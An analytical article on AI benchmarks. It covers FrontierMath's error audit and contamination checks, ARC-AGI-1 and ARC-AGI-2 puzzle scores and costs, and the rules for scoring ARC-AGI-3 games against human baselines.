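Epoch AI tested six models for FrontierMath's launch in November 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all scored below 2%. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, looked at some of the research-level problems and called them "extremely challenging". When Tier 4 followed in July 2025, the top score was about 5%, and Epoch AI suggested that AI might not solve some of the tier's problems for decades.

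The table gives later Tier 4 results on the private problems. Epoch AI has published two Tier 4 problems as samples, which leaves 48 private problems in the original version (v1) and 41 in the corrected version (v2).

| Date | Model or system | Version | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | v1 | 6 of 48 | 13% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | v1 | 15 of 48 | 31% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | v1 | 18 of 48 | 38% |
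| First half of 2026 | AI co-mathematician | v1 | 23 of 48 | 48% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | v2 | 36 of 41 | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | v2 | 40 of 41 | 97.6% |

The first result comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which notes that GPT-5 Pro beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by only one problem. The second comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and the third from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The Fable 5 result comes from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, which also reports 87% for Fable 5 on Tiers 1–3 and about 75% for GPT-5.5 on Tier 4. 量子位 reports a higher Tier 4 score for Fable 5, 90.2%, a difference of one problem out of 41.

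Google's AI co-mathematician is a harness for existing models. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a coordinating agent that divides a research question into parallel lines of work. Other agents search the literature, write and run code, attempt proofs and review the results. Google built the system to work with a mathematician, so the team added a mode in which it receives only the problem and must return a final answer within 48 hours. Epoch AI's staff entered the Tier 4 problems and collected the answers, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work.

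Google's co-mathematician solved 48% of the problems, compared with 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on. It solved three problems that no system had solved before, but failed on two that others had solved. Zheng and colleagues credit the parallel work, the reviews and the tools for the improvement. But the co-mathematician also had no token limit, while the standard harness had restricted Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from a better-organised search and how much from a longer one.

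In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. A problem counts as solved if any model has solved it on any attempt, so saturation does not mean that Astra can solve every problem each time it tries. Astra's own score was one problem short of 100%. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote that last problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but that Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

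FrontierMath scores do not support Yang-Hui He's conclusion that AI can now solve about 90% of well-defined research problems in any branch of mathematics, fully automatically. Every FrontierMath problem has an answer that its author already knew and could express as an exact object, and most research questions have neither property. Astra solved only two of the 68 open problems in FrontierMath Erdős, which Burnham (2026) introduced in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*.

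### How much of the benchmark was within reach in 2025

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) estimates how many Tier 1–3 problems the models available in October 2025 could solve at all. The best single run on those tiers had scored 29% at the time.

Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on all 290 private problems 32 times. The share that GPT-5 had solved at least once rose from 29% after one run to 35% after two, 39% after four, 43% after eight, 45% after 16 and 46% after 32. The gains shrank overall as the number of runs doubled, and Epoch AI guessed that further runs would never take the total past 50%. It also gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and GPT-5 solved none of them.

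Epoch AI then added every run it had of other models. Together, the runs had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. At least two of the six groups of runs had solved 140 of these problems. The 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other group solved, while ChatGPT Agent solved 14, probably because it was the only system that could search the web. Epoch AI estimated that, even with more runs, all these models together could solve at most about 70% of the problems. It generously assumed that another 10% contained errors, which left about 20% that were sound but probably too hard.

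Epoch AI wanted to know whether later gains would come from models becoming more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve, or from solving problems no model had solved before. On Tier 4, much of the gain came from previously unsolved problems. In October 2025, models had together solved nine of the 48 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 a few months later, so at least half of those were problems no model had solved in October.

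### The errors in the first version

Epoch AI's early estimates of the error rate were much too low. At launch, it had a random sample of problems reviewed again and found errors in about one in 20. In October 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems. OpenAI then noticed more mistakes than expected while testing its models, and Epoch AI began a full audit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 searched the problems for possible errors, and mathematicians reviewed what they found. In a notice dated 11 May 2026 in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* (2026), Epoch AI reported that the AI-assisted stage had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and said it believed most of the flags were valid.

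The corrected version of FrontierMath appeared on 12 June. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), Epoch AI had revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

Errors on this scale are less surprising given how much work it takes to check a problem. A reviewer may need days to solve one independently, and few people know the relevant field. Even the public problems received little scrutiny. The essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* pointed out that a formula in the first sample problem made no sense as printed. Its author noticed this in five minutes, but apparently nobody had reported it in the four months the problem had been online.

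A good model usually loses a point on a faulty problem. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a mistake in the wording of another public problem. Several models had been giving 281718171540, which was the right answer to the question as worded but not the answer its author intended. If a fraction f of the problems are faulty in this way, a model that solves a fraction s of the sound ones scores about (1 − f)s. If a third of the problems were faulty, a perfect model would score about 67%.

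This is close to the 70% that Epoch AI estimated as the limit for the models of October 2025. Some of the problems that seemed too hard for those models may instead have had wrong answers. The calculation is rough, because a problem with a minor error may still be answerable. The first sample problem's author had heard of models getting approximately the right answer despite the faulty formula, presumably because they inferred the intended question.

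The corrections could also explain much of the jump in Tier 4 scores between v1 and v2. The AI co-mathematician solved 23 of the 48 private problems on v1. Epoch AI removed seven of those 48 and corrected ten to 12, which left 29 to 31 unchanged. If all 23 solved problems were among the unchanged ones, the system solved 74% to 79% of them, so its 48% on v1 could represent about the same ability as a score in that range on v2. By the same reasoning, GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would become about 60%. These are upper estimates, since some of the faulty problems may still have given points. But they suggest that the rise from 48% to Claude Fable 5's 88% greatly overstates how much the models improved.

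Faulty problems are less likely to change the ranking. If two models can solve 80% and 60% of the sound problems, and a third of all problems are unanswerable, they will score about 53% and 40%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 13, but the order is the same. Faulty problems change the order only if they affect some models more than others, or if two models are very close. Small uneven effects do occur. In January 2026 Epoch AI discovered that its grader had been rejecting correct answers to one Tier 4 problem. GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2, all from OpenAI, gained a point from the correction.

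The audit may also be biased. Two language models selected the suspicious problems, so the audit was more likely to catch errors where the models' answers differed from the stored one. If a model made the same mistake as the problem's author, the error could easily have survived. This would make v2 scores slightly too high, though the review by mathematicians should limit the effect.

### OpenAI's funding and the o3 scores

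OpenAI commissioned the original 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI kept the right to test any model on them and publish the results. Epoch AI did not disclose OpenAI's role until December 2024, after it had launched the benchmark and around the time OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored 25%. Some mathematicians who wrote problems did not know that OpenAI was paying for them. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the material.

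A developer with access to the problems could benefit without training on them directly, by writing similar problems for training or by comparing several versions of a model on the benchmark and keeping the best one. The contributor who replied to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* thought OpenAI was probably optimising for FrontierMath at least indirectly.

Doubts grew when Epoch AI could not reproduce OpenAI's results. OpenAI reported that o3-mini, at high reasoning effort and with a Python tool, solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt. Epoch AI tested the same model and got 11%. The results for o3 differed similarly. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote in the comments on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that the announcement of each model had included two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more.

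Epoch AI suggests three possible reasons for the difference. OpenAI may have used a better harness, it may have let its models think for longer, and it used a set of 180 problems where Epoch AI used 290. The choice of problems cannot explain the whole gap. Epoch AI's score of 11% on 290 problems means about 32 correct answers. Even if all 32 were among OpenAI's 180 problems, Epoch AI's run would have scored only about 18% on that set, compared with OpenAI's 32%.

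Longer thinking seems the most likely cause. Glazer had the reasoning records from OpenAI's high-scoring run of o3-mini, which were extremely long, and the model used the extra length to question its own work and catch many of its errors. This is evidence of real problem-solving, because a model that had memorised the answers would not have needed to do this. But Glazer was also fairly sure that the public could not get the performance OpenAI reported from the model.

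The 25% score for o3 also misled people about what the model could do. Glazer himself had expected a model with that score to easily win a gold medal at the IMO, which requires proofs. The essayist tried o3-mini on problems from a Hungarian school competition and judged it to be about as good as the country's best 8th-grade student. One problem asked whether a grasshopper could visit every positive whole number exactly once while making jumps of every possible length exactly once. Five Hungarian pupils aged about 14 or 15 had solved it, but o3-mini failed every time.

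The essay blamed the format because a problem with a single numerical answer often depends more on careful calculation than on a new idea, even when its writers try hard to avoid this. The weakness in proofs did not last long. Google DeepMind's system reached the gold standard at the IMO that same summer, scoring 35 out of 42 points.

### What the held-out problems can show

Epoch AI withholds part of the benchmark from OpenAI so that it can look for signs of an unfair advantage. Before the June 2026 audit, OpenAI had the text of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4 it had 28 problems with their solutions, and nothing from the other 20. Epoch AI checked whether GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, as a model that had learned from those solutions should.

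| | OpenAI has the solutions | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Neither difference is statistically significant. On Tier 4, the model solved 11 of the 20 problems OpenAI had never seen and 7 of the 28 shared ones. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives about a 7% probability that a split at least this uneven would happen by chance.

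The Tier 4 result is good evidence against large-scale memorisation. If GPT-5.4 Pro had memorised the 28 solutions, it would have solved nearly all of those problems rather than a quarter. It would even have scored points on the faulty problems by repeating their faulty answers. The audit therefore makes a sharper test possible, because a model is very unlikely to match an author's wrong 20-digit answer unless it has seen that answer or made the same mistake.

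A smaller advantage could easily go unnoticed. On Tiers 1–3, the model did 10 points better on problems for which OpenAI had the solutions, with a 95% interval for the difference of about −5 to 25 points. The results are compatible with either no benefit or a substantial one. OpenAI also had the text of the held-out problems in these tiers and could have worked out the solutions itself, which would make the comparison less likely to reveal an advantage.

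The two groups of Tier 4 problems may also differ in difficulty. GPT-5 Pro had shown the same pattern in October 2025, when five of the eight problems it solved over two runs were among the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. If those 20 are easier, their lower difficulty could hide a modest benefit from access to the other 28. Comparing OpenAI's models with other developers' on both groups would help separate the two effects, because a difference in difficulty should affect all the models but access could benefit only OpenAI's.

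Comparing scores on the shared and held-out problems cannot detect help that applies equally to both. If OpenAI used the shared problems to decide what to train on, its models would improve on the held-out problems too, because the same kinds of mathematicians wrote both sets in the same format. The improvement would be real, but it might be larger on FrontierMath than in mathematics generally. A developer does not need access to the shared problems to get a high score. OpenAI had exclusive access, yet Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored at least 88% on Tier 4, higher than the 83% that 量子位 reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

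## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: inferring a rule from a few examples

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are collections of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Most of the puzzles take an ordinary person a few minutes and no preparation, whereas FrontierMath's problems require years of mathematical training. Language models did badly on the puzzles for years. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, but the company's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026. Models have become better at the puzzles, but it is harder to tell whether they have become better at learning unfamiliar things, which the puzzles' designer wanted to measure.

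### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet created the original puzzles while working at Google, to accompany the theory of intelligence he set out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine. A person who plays chess well must have learned the game, which suggests that they could learn other things, but a chess program may play well only because its developers wrote the skill in or gave it an enormous number of games to learn from. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed.

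His formula takes an average over many tasks. In outline, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

- **Value** is the weight the evaluator gives to the task. For human-like intelligence, tasks that matter to people get a high value and irrelevant ones get none.
- **Skill** is the level of performance the system reaches after training. If it reaches that level only some of the time, the task contributes less.
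- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of the solution that a system would still have to work out if it already had the simplest program that fits its training examples. It is 0 if that program also handles every new case.
- **Priors** are the share of the solution built into the system before training.
- **Experience** is the relevant new information the system receives during training. Material it has already absorbed adds nothing, but a slow learner that needs many repetitions builds up a larger total.

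Chollet measures the last three terms by the length of computer programs. If the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long, but would be only 800 bits long if it could use what the system already contains, the system's priors for that task are 0.2. Suppose two systems with these priors reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. If the first needs 0.3 units of experience and the second needs 0.8, the task contributes twice as much to the first system's intelligence (0.5/0.5 against 0.5/1.0).

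Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. The puzzles are a practical substitute. Every solver gets the same few examples, and the rules depend only on knowledge that nearly everyone has, so priors and experience should be roughly equal across solvers and differences in score should reflect intelligence. This reasoning fails if a developer gives a model a lot of practice beforehand, because practice increases the experience term while the score measures only skill.

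Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only valid one. The commentary *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word.

### A puzzle worked through

Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, describe an easy ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with three rows and three columns. Each row of the input contains one grey cell, and each row of the output is a single colour. An example pair might look like this, with dots for the black cells:

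| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | · · grey | green green green |
| Middle row | · grey · | yellow yellow yellow |
| Bottom row | grey · · | red red red |

At least two rules fit this pair. The colour could depend on the height of the row, so that the top row is always green, or on the column of the grey cell. Suppose another example has its grey cells on the left, in the middle and on the left, and its output rows are red, yellow and red. The top row is no longer green, so the colour can't depend on height. If the test grid has grey cells in the middle, on the right and on the right, the answer is a yellow row above two green ones.

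The solver has to choose the size of the output grid and get every cell right, with no partial credit. It gets two attempts, partly because some puzzles are ambiguous. A few examples never fully determine a rule. Beger and colleagues point to another researcher's program that extends this puzzle to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. Its rule fits the original examples, but a solver would have little reason to think of it. People and machines can agree on an answer only if they favor similar rules.

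Chollet based the puzzles on assumptions that people probably share from birth or early childhood. He took them from the theory of core knowledge in developmental psychology, and they are known as core knowledge priors:

- Objects hold together, continue to exist, and affect one another only by contact.
- Some objects are agents that pursue goals, as when one shape seems to chase another.
- Small quantities can be counted, compared, added and subtracted.
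- Space has distances, directions, and an inside and outside.

The puzzles avoid language, learned symbols such as arrows, and acquired concepts such as "cat". The public training puzzles introduce the core ideas to machines that lack them.

### Making the puzzles harder to search

ARC-AGI-1 was vulnerable to brute-force search, a weakness that *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) traces back to the first public competition in 2020. The best entry solved only 20% of the private puzzles, but all the entries together solved 49%, mostly by brute-force search. Such a program tries combinations of simple operations, such as rotating a grid or changing a colour, until one combination turns every example input into its output. It then applies that combination to the test grid. With 100 operations there are 10,000 two-step combinations but 10 billion five-step ones, so search works well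 for short rules but quickly becomes impractical for longer ones.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that now runs the tests and competitions, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It excluded every puzzle that a 2020 entry had solved from the evaluation sets. The new puzzles generally have larger grids, more objects and several rules that interact. In one, coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes serve as a key, and the solver must give each shape the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. In another, the solver stacks shapes on the left or right depending on the colour of their outlines. Some puzzles have to be solved step by step because each object's position depends on where the previous one ended up.

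People also find ARC-AGI-2 puzzles harder than ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports average solving times of about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1 and 5 minutes for ARC-AGI-2, although Chollet and colleagues had reported 2.7 minutes for ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-2 has three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each. Anyone can download the public set. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, which means sending the puzzles to the developers' servers and risking a leak. It keeps the private set for final competition results and runs the entries offline. Every ARC-AGI-1 competition from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 private puzzles, and the organisers released about 10,000 scores on them. Contestants could use these scores to adapt their programs to those puzzles without seeing them.

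Published scores often come from different sets. According to its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, ARC Prize verifies results on the semi-private sets, while developers report their own on the public ones.

### What "humans solve 100%" means

The claim that humans solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 refers to the combined results of a group of people. Between November 2024 and May 2025, 407 people tried candidate puzzles on computers in a conference room. They received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. ARC Prize kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved at least one of its test grids within two attempts.

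This selection rule produces the 100% figure almost by definition. Even without it, a group can do much better than its individual members. If five people each have an independent 66% chance of solving any puzzle, the chance that at least two of them solve a given puzzle is about 95%.

Individuals did far less well, averaging 60% according to ARC Prize (2025) when it launched the benchmark. Chollet and colleagues later reported that 62% of all attempts at test grids succeeded, including attempts at rejected puzzles, and 66% of attempts at the puzzles they kept. The success rate was 75% when each puzzle counted equally, regardless of how many people tried it. The figures for the final puzzles are probably slightly too high, because the same attempts helped decide which puzzles to keep. For example, a puzzle that only two people tried could be kept only if both solved it.

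Two people attempted the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. They scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every puzzle (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). Two people are too small a sample to tell us much about people in general. ARC Prize gives an average of 64.2% on the public puzzles, while *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) cites 77% from a New York University study of online workers.

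The choice of human baseline can change the conclusion. Vahdati and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 Pro's 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2 with human performance of 100% and reported a gap of about 46 points. The model was only about six points behind the average tester. GPT-5.6 Sol's 92.5% is far above the average tester's score, but the fairest comparison with the human 100% would be the share of puzzles that at least two of several models solve.

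### Scores and their cost

From 2020 to early 2024, developers scaled up their language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best ARC-AGI-1 score rose only to about 34%. Progress then became much faster. The results in the table come from ARC Prize, Vahdati and colleagues, and two papers by Chollet and colleagues. The July 2026 score comes from Agarwal and Jain's survey.

| Date | System | Test | Score | Cost per puzzle |
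|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | the ARChitects (competition winner) | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% | $0.25 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, low compute | ARC-AGI-1 | 76% | about $200 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, high compute | ARC-AGI-1 | 88% | about $20,000 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC-AGI-1 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| May 2025 | o3, medium effort | ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% | – |
| November 2025 | NVARC (competition winner) | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% | $0.20 |
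| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | $0.81 |
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | ARC-AGI-2 | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% | – |

OpenAI never released the system that produced the o3-preview results. The version of o3 it did release scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at medium effort and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues treat ARC-AGI-2 scores below 5% as noise, so the 3.0% is effectively zero.

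The cost of the 88% score is also uncertain. Vahdati and colleagues put it at $4,500 per puzzle, and calculate that the price of a similar result fell 390-fold in about a year, to $11.64 with GPT-5.2 Pro. They attribute much of the fall to running fewer attempts in parallel. With the $20,000 estimate, the fall would be about 1,700-fold. The human testers cost $17 per puzzle, mostly because of an attendance fee, and ARC Prize thinks $2 to $5 is achievable. By early 2026, the best model therefore cost less per puzzle than the human testers had, though probably not less than human testing could cost.

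The top scores on ARC-AGI-2, like those on FrontierMath, are now too close to show which model is better. On 120 puzzles, 92.5% means 111 correct answers, and the 95.0% in OpenAI's own table of results would mean 114, a difference of three puzzles.

### What raised the scores

The winners of both the 2024 and 2025 competitions used test-time training. A network normally stops learning before a test begins, but here it learns from the examples in each new puzzle before it answers. A few pairs of grids are too little to learn from, so developers make altered copies. Rotations and reflections give eight versions of a grid, and there are about 3.6 million ways to swap the ten colours. The system may then solve several altered versions of the test grid, reverse the changes and choose the most common answer.

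NVARC, the winning team in 2025, also trained on many synthetic puzzles. Its entry was a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters, according to NVIDIA, where both team members work. Vahdati and colleagues write that the team needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24%. Chollet had tried to prevent this in 2019 by choosing puzzles that were hard to generate artificially, so that developers couldn't get a high score just by giving a system more practice. By his formula, a system that needed this much experience is less intelligent than one that reached the same score without it.

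Refinement loops use the answers that come with the examples. A system proposes a rule in English or as a program, tries it on the examples, checks for mistakes and revises the rule. A loop that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

Reasoning models can do something similar within a chain of thought, by proposing a rule, noticing that it fails and trying another. Longer reasoning isn't always necessary. Chollet and colleagues' report on the 2025 competition mentions an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. But longer reasoning did help on the benchmark as a whole. GPT-4.5, which did not reason at length before answering, scored 10.3% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 76% for o3-preview a few months earlier.

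### How far small specialised networks get

Some very small networks also score well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the possibility that the benchmark measures aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. A network that can only solve ARC puzzles is a good test of this objection.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC (76,000 parameters) | 20% | 4% |
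| Vakde's small transformer | 44% | 7% |
| Tiny Recursive Model (7 million parameters) | 45% | 8% |
| Simplified version of the Tiny Recursive Model | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| Cognizant's model (75 million parameters) | 76% | 17% |
| Eight Cognizant models together | 80% | 22% |

CompressARC starts from random settings and trains on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes. The Tiny Recursive Model produces a draft answer and revises it up to 16 times. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports results for a simplified version and for a larger competing model, which scored 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde trained a network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card (*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*). Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network that needed just over four hours on a more powerful card.

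Most of these networks train on the examples from the evaluation puzzles as well as the training set, but not on the test answers. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a common arrangement, in which the network learns a separate code for each puzzle from up to 1,000 altered copies. When it answers, it receives that code and the test grid but not the examples, so it cannot attempt a new puzzle without further training. It is also hard to tell how much the network itself contributes. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) notes that the original study of the Tiny Recursive Model did not fully separate the network's effect from that of altered copies and voting.

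The objection is persuasive for ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant's network cannot hold a conversation or write software, yet it matched the 76% that o3-preview scored with low compute. Its result comes from the public set, which is generally easier than the private one. But even a somewhat lower score would show that doing well on these puzzles does not require general ability. Under Chollet's definition, the network might be an efficient learner, but only within a very narrow range of tasks.

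ARC-AGI-2 separates large and small systems much better than ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant's single model scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 but 17% on ARC-AGI-2, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell only from 93.0% to 68.8%. Vahdati and colleagues found two- to threefold drops between the two tests for all types of system and concluded that they shared a basic weakness at combining rules. Opus 4.6's smaller drop and GPT-5.6 Sol's later score of 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 suggest that the weakness was not fundamental, at least for the largest models.

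Simple search can still solve some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program with no neural network that searches for short rules. It solved 16 of the 120 public puzzles (13.33%) at $0.000035 each.

### Signs of overfitting

Large models may also score higher partly because they are familiar with the puzzles. When ARC Prize tests a language model, it presents each grid as rows of numbers and never mentions ARC or the colours. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 Deep Think still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the correct ARC colours. Chollet and colleagues concluded that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. As with FrontierMath's held-out problems, keeping the test puzzles private offers little protection against this, because the private puzzles closely resemble the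 public ones.

The colour codes strongly suggest that models were exposed to ARC data, but they reveal little about how that exposure affected performance. Developers are allowed to train on the public training puzzles, and a model could learn the codes from them and still work out each new rule itself. Chollet and colleagues believe the exposure helps models, but they cannot say how much or whether developers intended it.

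Beger and colleagues looked for a more direct sign of shallow learning. They gave five models the 400 training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, with five additional tests for each rule. The models had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five new pairs followed it, invent a valid pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual format. Each of the five models passed every additional test on between 21% and 58% of the puzzles, and on between 1% and 8% of 50 new puzzles.

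Some of this drop is arithmetic, since small chances of failure add up over five tests. When a model wrote a correct program for a training puzzle's rule but failed another test on the same puzzle, its wrong answer agreed with its program only 21.1% of the time, so most of these mistakes did not come from consistently following a different rule. However, the models mostly ran at low reasoning effort, and Beger and colleagues did not run a formal study of people, who might also make mistakes when they can solve a puzzle but have to use its rule in five other ways.

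### Whether cost limits keep the test informative

ARC Prize accepts that brute-force search could solve every puzzle given unlimited time and money, but says that this would not be intelligence. Its *Leaderboard* therefore plots each score against the cost per puzzle. The 2025 competition also set a fixed limit. Each entry had 12 hours on four graphics cards, about $50 worth of computing, to solve 240 puzzles without internet access, which works out to three minutes and about 20 cents per puzzle.

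Under these limits, ARC-AGI-2 still distinguishes between systems. The top three entries in 2025 scored 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64%. Case and Danger later combined their search program with NVARC's entry and reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, still far below the 85% target. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* says that 2026 is the last year of official contests on this version and that the grand prize will go to the top score. Entries are due by 2 November 2026, and results are due on 4 December.

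Cost is a weaker safeguard against practice. Chollet's formula accounts for knowledge and experience, and he treats computing efficiency as a separate quantity that one could add. The cost per puzzle includes the computing needed to answer, but not what the developer spent on training. NVARC's entry was cheap to run even though it had trained on a huge number of synthetic puzzles. A low cost per puzzle can therefore rule out an exhaustive search, but a model may answer cheaply because it has already practised on thousands of similar puzzles.

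## ARC-AGI-3: learning an unfamiliar game, and how much the harness matters

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 short computer games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. ARC Prize released the games in March 2026 because it believed that developers had, deliberately or not, trained their models on so many ARC-style puzzles that the models no longer needed to learn much during the test. Between them, people who had never seen the games could win every one, while the best language model scored 0.50%. Less than six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

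### A game without instructions

On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses one action. The game then returns a new grid, or a short series of grids if something moves across the screen. *ARC-AGI-3* lists seven possible actions: five keys, an undo, and selecting a cell by its coordinates. Each game uses only some of them. Nothing changes between turns, so reaction speed doesn't matter. People see the grid as a picture, but a language model gets it as text.

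The five-sentence prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that it must reply with its next action. It also tells the model that its whole reply will still be available on the next turn.

In a game called tu93, the player moves through a maze with guards and patrols. In s5i5, selecting certain cells lengthens, shortens or rotates parts of a mechanism. The names are arbitrary codes. The designers also left out letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go", and relied on the same core knowledge priors as the earlier puzzles. The public games have six to ten levels each. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

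The designers wanted each game to be new, so that practice on one would help little with another. To test this, they checked whether one program could solve two games and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

ARC-AGI-3 was also designed to stop programs from winning by trial and error. In a preview contest in 2025, the best entry scored 12.58% on three hidden games with a small neural network that predicted which actions would change the screen. It tried as many moves as possible until some combination won. In the final version, random play should win a level less than once in 10,000 attempts. Tutorial levels can be easier, and the chance is 1 in 355 on the first level of the game ls20.

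Anyone can play 25 of the games. As it did for ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize keeps the rest in a semi-private set and a private set. Each of these sets has 55 games.

### Counting moves

The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with people. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, the technical report gives the level score as

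S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Suppose the baseline is 20 actions.

| Model's actions | h/a | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.18, capped at 1.15 | 132% |
| 20 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 25 | 0.80 | 64% |
| 40 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 4% |

Because the ratio is squared, a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit instead of half.

The game score is a weighted average of the level scores, in which later levels count for more:

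game score = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

Unfinished levels score 0, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the model finished. A model that finishes only the first four levels of a five-level game can get at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it plays. The overall result is the average of the game scores.

ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent about the cap. The formula above squares it, which allows a level score of 132%, but *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* limits the level score to 115%. A model that reaches the cap on the first four levels of a five-level game but takes twice the baseline number of actions on the last would score 96.5% under the formula and 85% under the methodology, so the discrepancy can matter a lot near the top of the scale.

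To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible because a level that takes this long is worth 4% at most. That is true of the level itself, but the stopped model also loses its chance at the later levels, which carry more weight.

### How people set the baseline

ARC Prize tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, on nearly the same terms as for ARC-AGI-2, including a $5 bonus for each game they completed. They had one attempt at each game, with a prompt to finish after 20 minutes and a strict limit of 30. The technical report gives 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458 participants. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed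 every level.

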